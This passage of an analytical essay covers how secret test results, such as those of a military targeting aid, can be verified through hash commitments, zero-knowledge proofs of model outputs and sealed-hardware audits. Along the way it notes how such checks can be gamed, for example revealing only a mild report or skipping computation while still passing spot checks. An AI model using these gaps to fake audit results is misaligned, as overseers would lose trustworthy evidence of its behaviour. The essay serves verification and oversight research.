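On their own, the official figures suggest that non-combatants made up between 2 and 5 percent of the dead. Estimates of non-combatant deaths from non-governmental organisations make that hard to accept without further evidence. The lowest of these estimates is about 1.7 times the government's upper limit. The two ranges don't overlap, so the kind of uncertainty the government had already allowed for cannot explain the gap.

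Because outside estimates existed, officials had to explain why their own count differed. ODNI said the government had secret intelligence showing that some people whom others counted as civilians belonged to armed groups. It said the government also collected video, intercepted communications and other evidence before and after each strike. It added that some outside estimates relied on local media, where terrorist groups had planted false stories. ODNI also denied that it treated every man of military age near a target as a combatant, and said it counted people of unclear status as non-combatants.

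All three reasons are plausible, and none can be checked against the totals. ODNI stated that it was not addressing specific incidents, and it gave no breakdown by country, year or strike. A researcher with evidence that a particular strike killed ten villagers could not tell whether the government had counted them as combatants, as non-combatants or not at all.

A list of the 473 strikes with dates, places and deaths would have let outsiders match the records one by one. Comparing total deaths would have been a smaller step. The official total is between 2,436 and 2,697. If outside groups counted about as many deaths, the dispute would be mainly over who was a combatant, as the government's first reason implies. If they counted many more, the government probably missed some.

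President Obama had ordered annual reports to follow, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reported 53 strikes in 2016. Because the requirement had been created by presidential order, President Trump could revoke it with an order of his own, and he did so in March 2019.

Outsiders can count failures less easily in tests than in wars. After a strike they can find graves and speak to relatives, and Patriot's misses appeared on television, but nobody outside the range saw the aid's 60 smoke trials. Once the aid was in use, relief workers and reporters could count the civilian vehicles that troops attacked after it mislabelled them. If the aid's error rate were published, they could compare it with that count.

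### Fingerprints of a secret report

Cryptography offers ways to check claims about files that stay secret. The simplest uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string or write a different file that gives the same string.

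On the day the testers sign their secret report on the aid, the army could publish the report's hash. This is called a commitment. The public learns nothing about the contents, but if the report is declassified in 2036, anyone can hash it and confirm that nobody has altered it since it was signed. A congressional committee with clearances could run the same check a week after the signing.

Before hashing the file, the army must add a long random string to it and keep the string secret until it discloses the file. Without the string, a file containing only the number of errors in smoke would have just 61 possible values, from 0 to 60. An enemy could hash all of them and see which one matched.

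The army could also publish a hash of each version of the aid's software. Readers would then know that the version in the field was not the one tested, without learning anything about either. Operating systems already work somewhat like this. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, contrasts them with AI models in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026). With AI models, Tang writes, no outsider can confirm that the inspected system is the one in use or that the test transcript is complete.

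An army could still commit to a false report, since a hash doesn't make the contents true. It could also commit to both a harsh report and a mild one, then reveal only the mild one. A register that allows only one commitment per test would prevent the army from choosing between reports in this way. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar system for public AI benchmarks. Participants commit to results before revealing them, and a blockchain, a shared public ledger, stores the record.

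### Proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is correct without learning anything else. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs for training, testing and using AI models.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies these cryptographic proofs to test results. The developer converts the model's calculations into a list of equations, runs the model on each test item, and produces a proof that a model with a particular hash gave each output. A further proof can combine the results into a single score without revealing the individual answers. Later, a user who doubts that the same model is in service can challenge the developer to prove that the model with that hash produced a new output.

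The army could prove that version 3.1 of the aid made nine errors on 60 secret images from the smoke trials without showing the public the software or the tarpaulins.

The obstacle was the amount of computation the proofs required. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes per token, or piece of a word, to prove the output of a language model with 250,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. *DiFR* (2025) cites a later method that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters. As recently as September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated the technique as still requiring research because of the computation it needs on the largest models.

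Two systems published that November are far faster. Anthropic and academic partners built FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and prove that a reply came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models whose parameters are public. The table's figures for FlashProve come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and those for zkLLM, an older system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

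| System | Parameters in the model | Time to prove | Time to check one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 | 46 minutes per token | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes per run of the model | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |

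The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the table shows only the rough trend. Proving still costs much more than just running the model, 72 to 94 times as much for FlashProve and 41 to 50 times for Sable, which makes it too expensive for most everyday use. A test involves far fewer requests. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per request, proving the 299 trials needed to show 99 percent reliability would cost about $19. FlashProve could prove 299 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 46 minutes on one graphics processor, after 39 minutes of preparation.

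Each system has a limitation that matters to an army. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's parameters. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the token that follows the text. That is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for a written intelligence report.

Both also prove the behaviour of a modified version of the model, not the original. Ordinary AI software uses decimal arithmetic whose rounding varies from run to run, so the designers replace it with exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in one set of texts, although its scores on two standard benchmarks were within two points of the original's. An army could avoid this discrepancy by giving troops the whole-number version it tested.

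*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes spot checks on the model as it runs. At the default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half of the compute-intensive calculations in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to one tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation.

### Audits in sealed hardware

Secure hardware can serve the same purpose with less mathematics, but it requires more trust in the hardware. Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip signs a statement of what ran inside the sealed area.

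In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer loads an encrypted model into such an area and the auditor loads an encrypted test. Neither side sees what the other loaded. The software inside runs the test and releases only one overall score. The chip then signs the score with hashes of the model, test code and test data, and the software posts it all in a public log. Users can later ask for evidence that they are talking to the audited model.

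The prototype ran a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's servers. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as the same processor without the sealed area. Compared with a graphics processor, it was about 48 times as expensive and about 110 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with sealed areas would cut the extra cost to about five times.

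Everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware, and attackers have broken into sealed areas before. The audit could run on chips from several makers, so that a false result would require several failures. But each extra chip is another place where the model or the test could leak, and an army might reasonably worry more about a leak than about a false result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that independent teams try to fake the signed statements and bypass the monitoring, which would be sensible before any army relied on either.

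### A valid proof of the wrong test

If the army used all of this perfectly, it could publish a valid proof that version 3.1 of the aid mislabelled fewer than 5 percent of 660 vehicles. That proof would reveal no more about the aid's failure in smoke than the vaguest tearline would. South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

The army could prove the results for smoke separately, but it would also supply the labels identifying which images show smoke and which vehicles are military. The proof would guarantee that the aid produced certain outputs from certain files, but not that the files came from a drone over a smoky field, that the smoke was as thick as in a real battle, or that anyone tested the tarpaulin. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses a related limit on quick checks, which become harder when a calculation depends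 on outside resources.

Someone with access to the secret plan therefore has to judge, before the trials begin, whether it covers the conditions that matter. An assessor who approves the plan could sign its hash, so that the army could later prove it had followed that same plan. Readers would still have to trust the assessor's judgment about conditions such as smoke, but the signature would identify the assessor.
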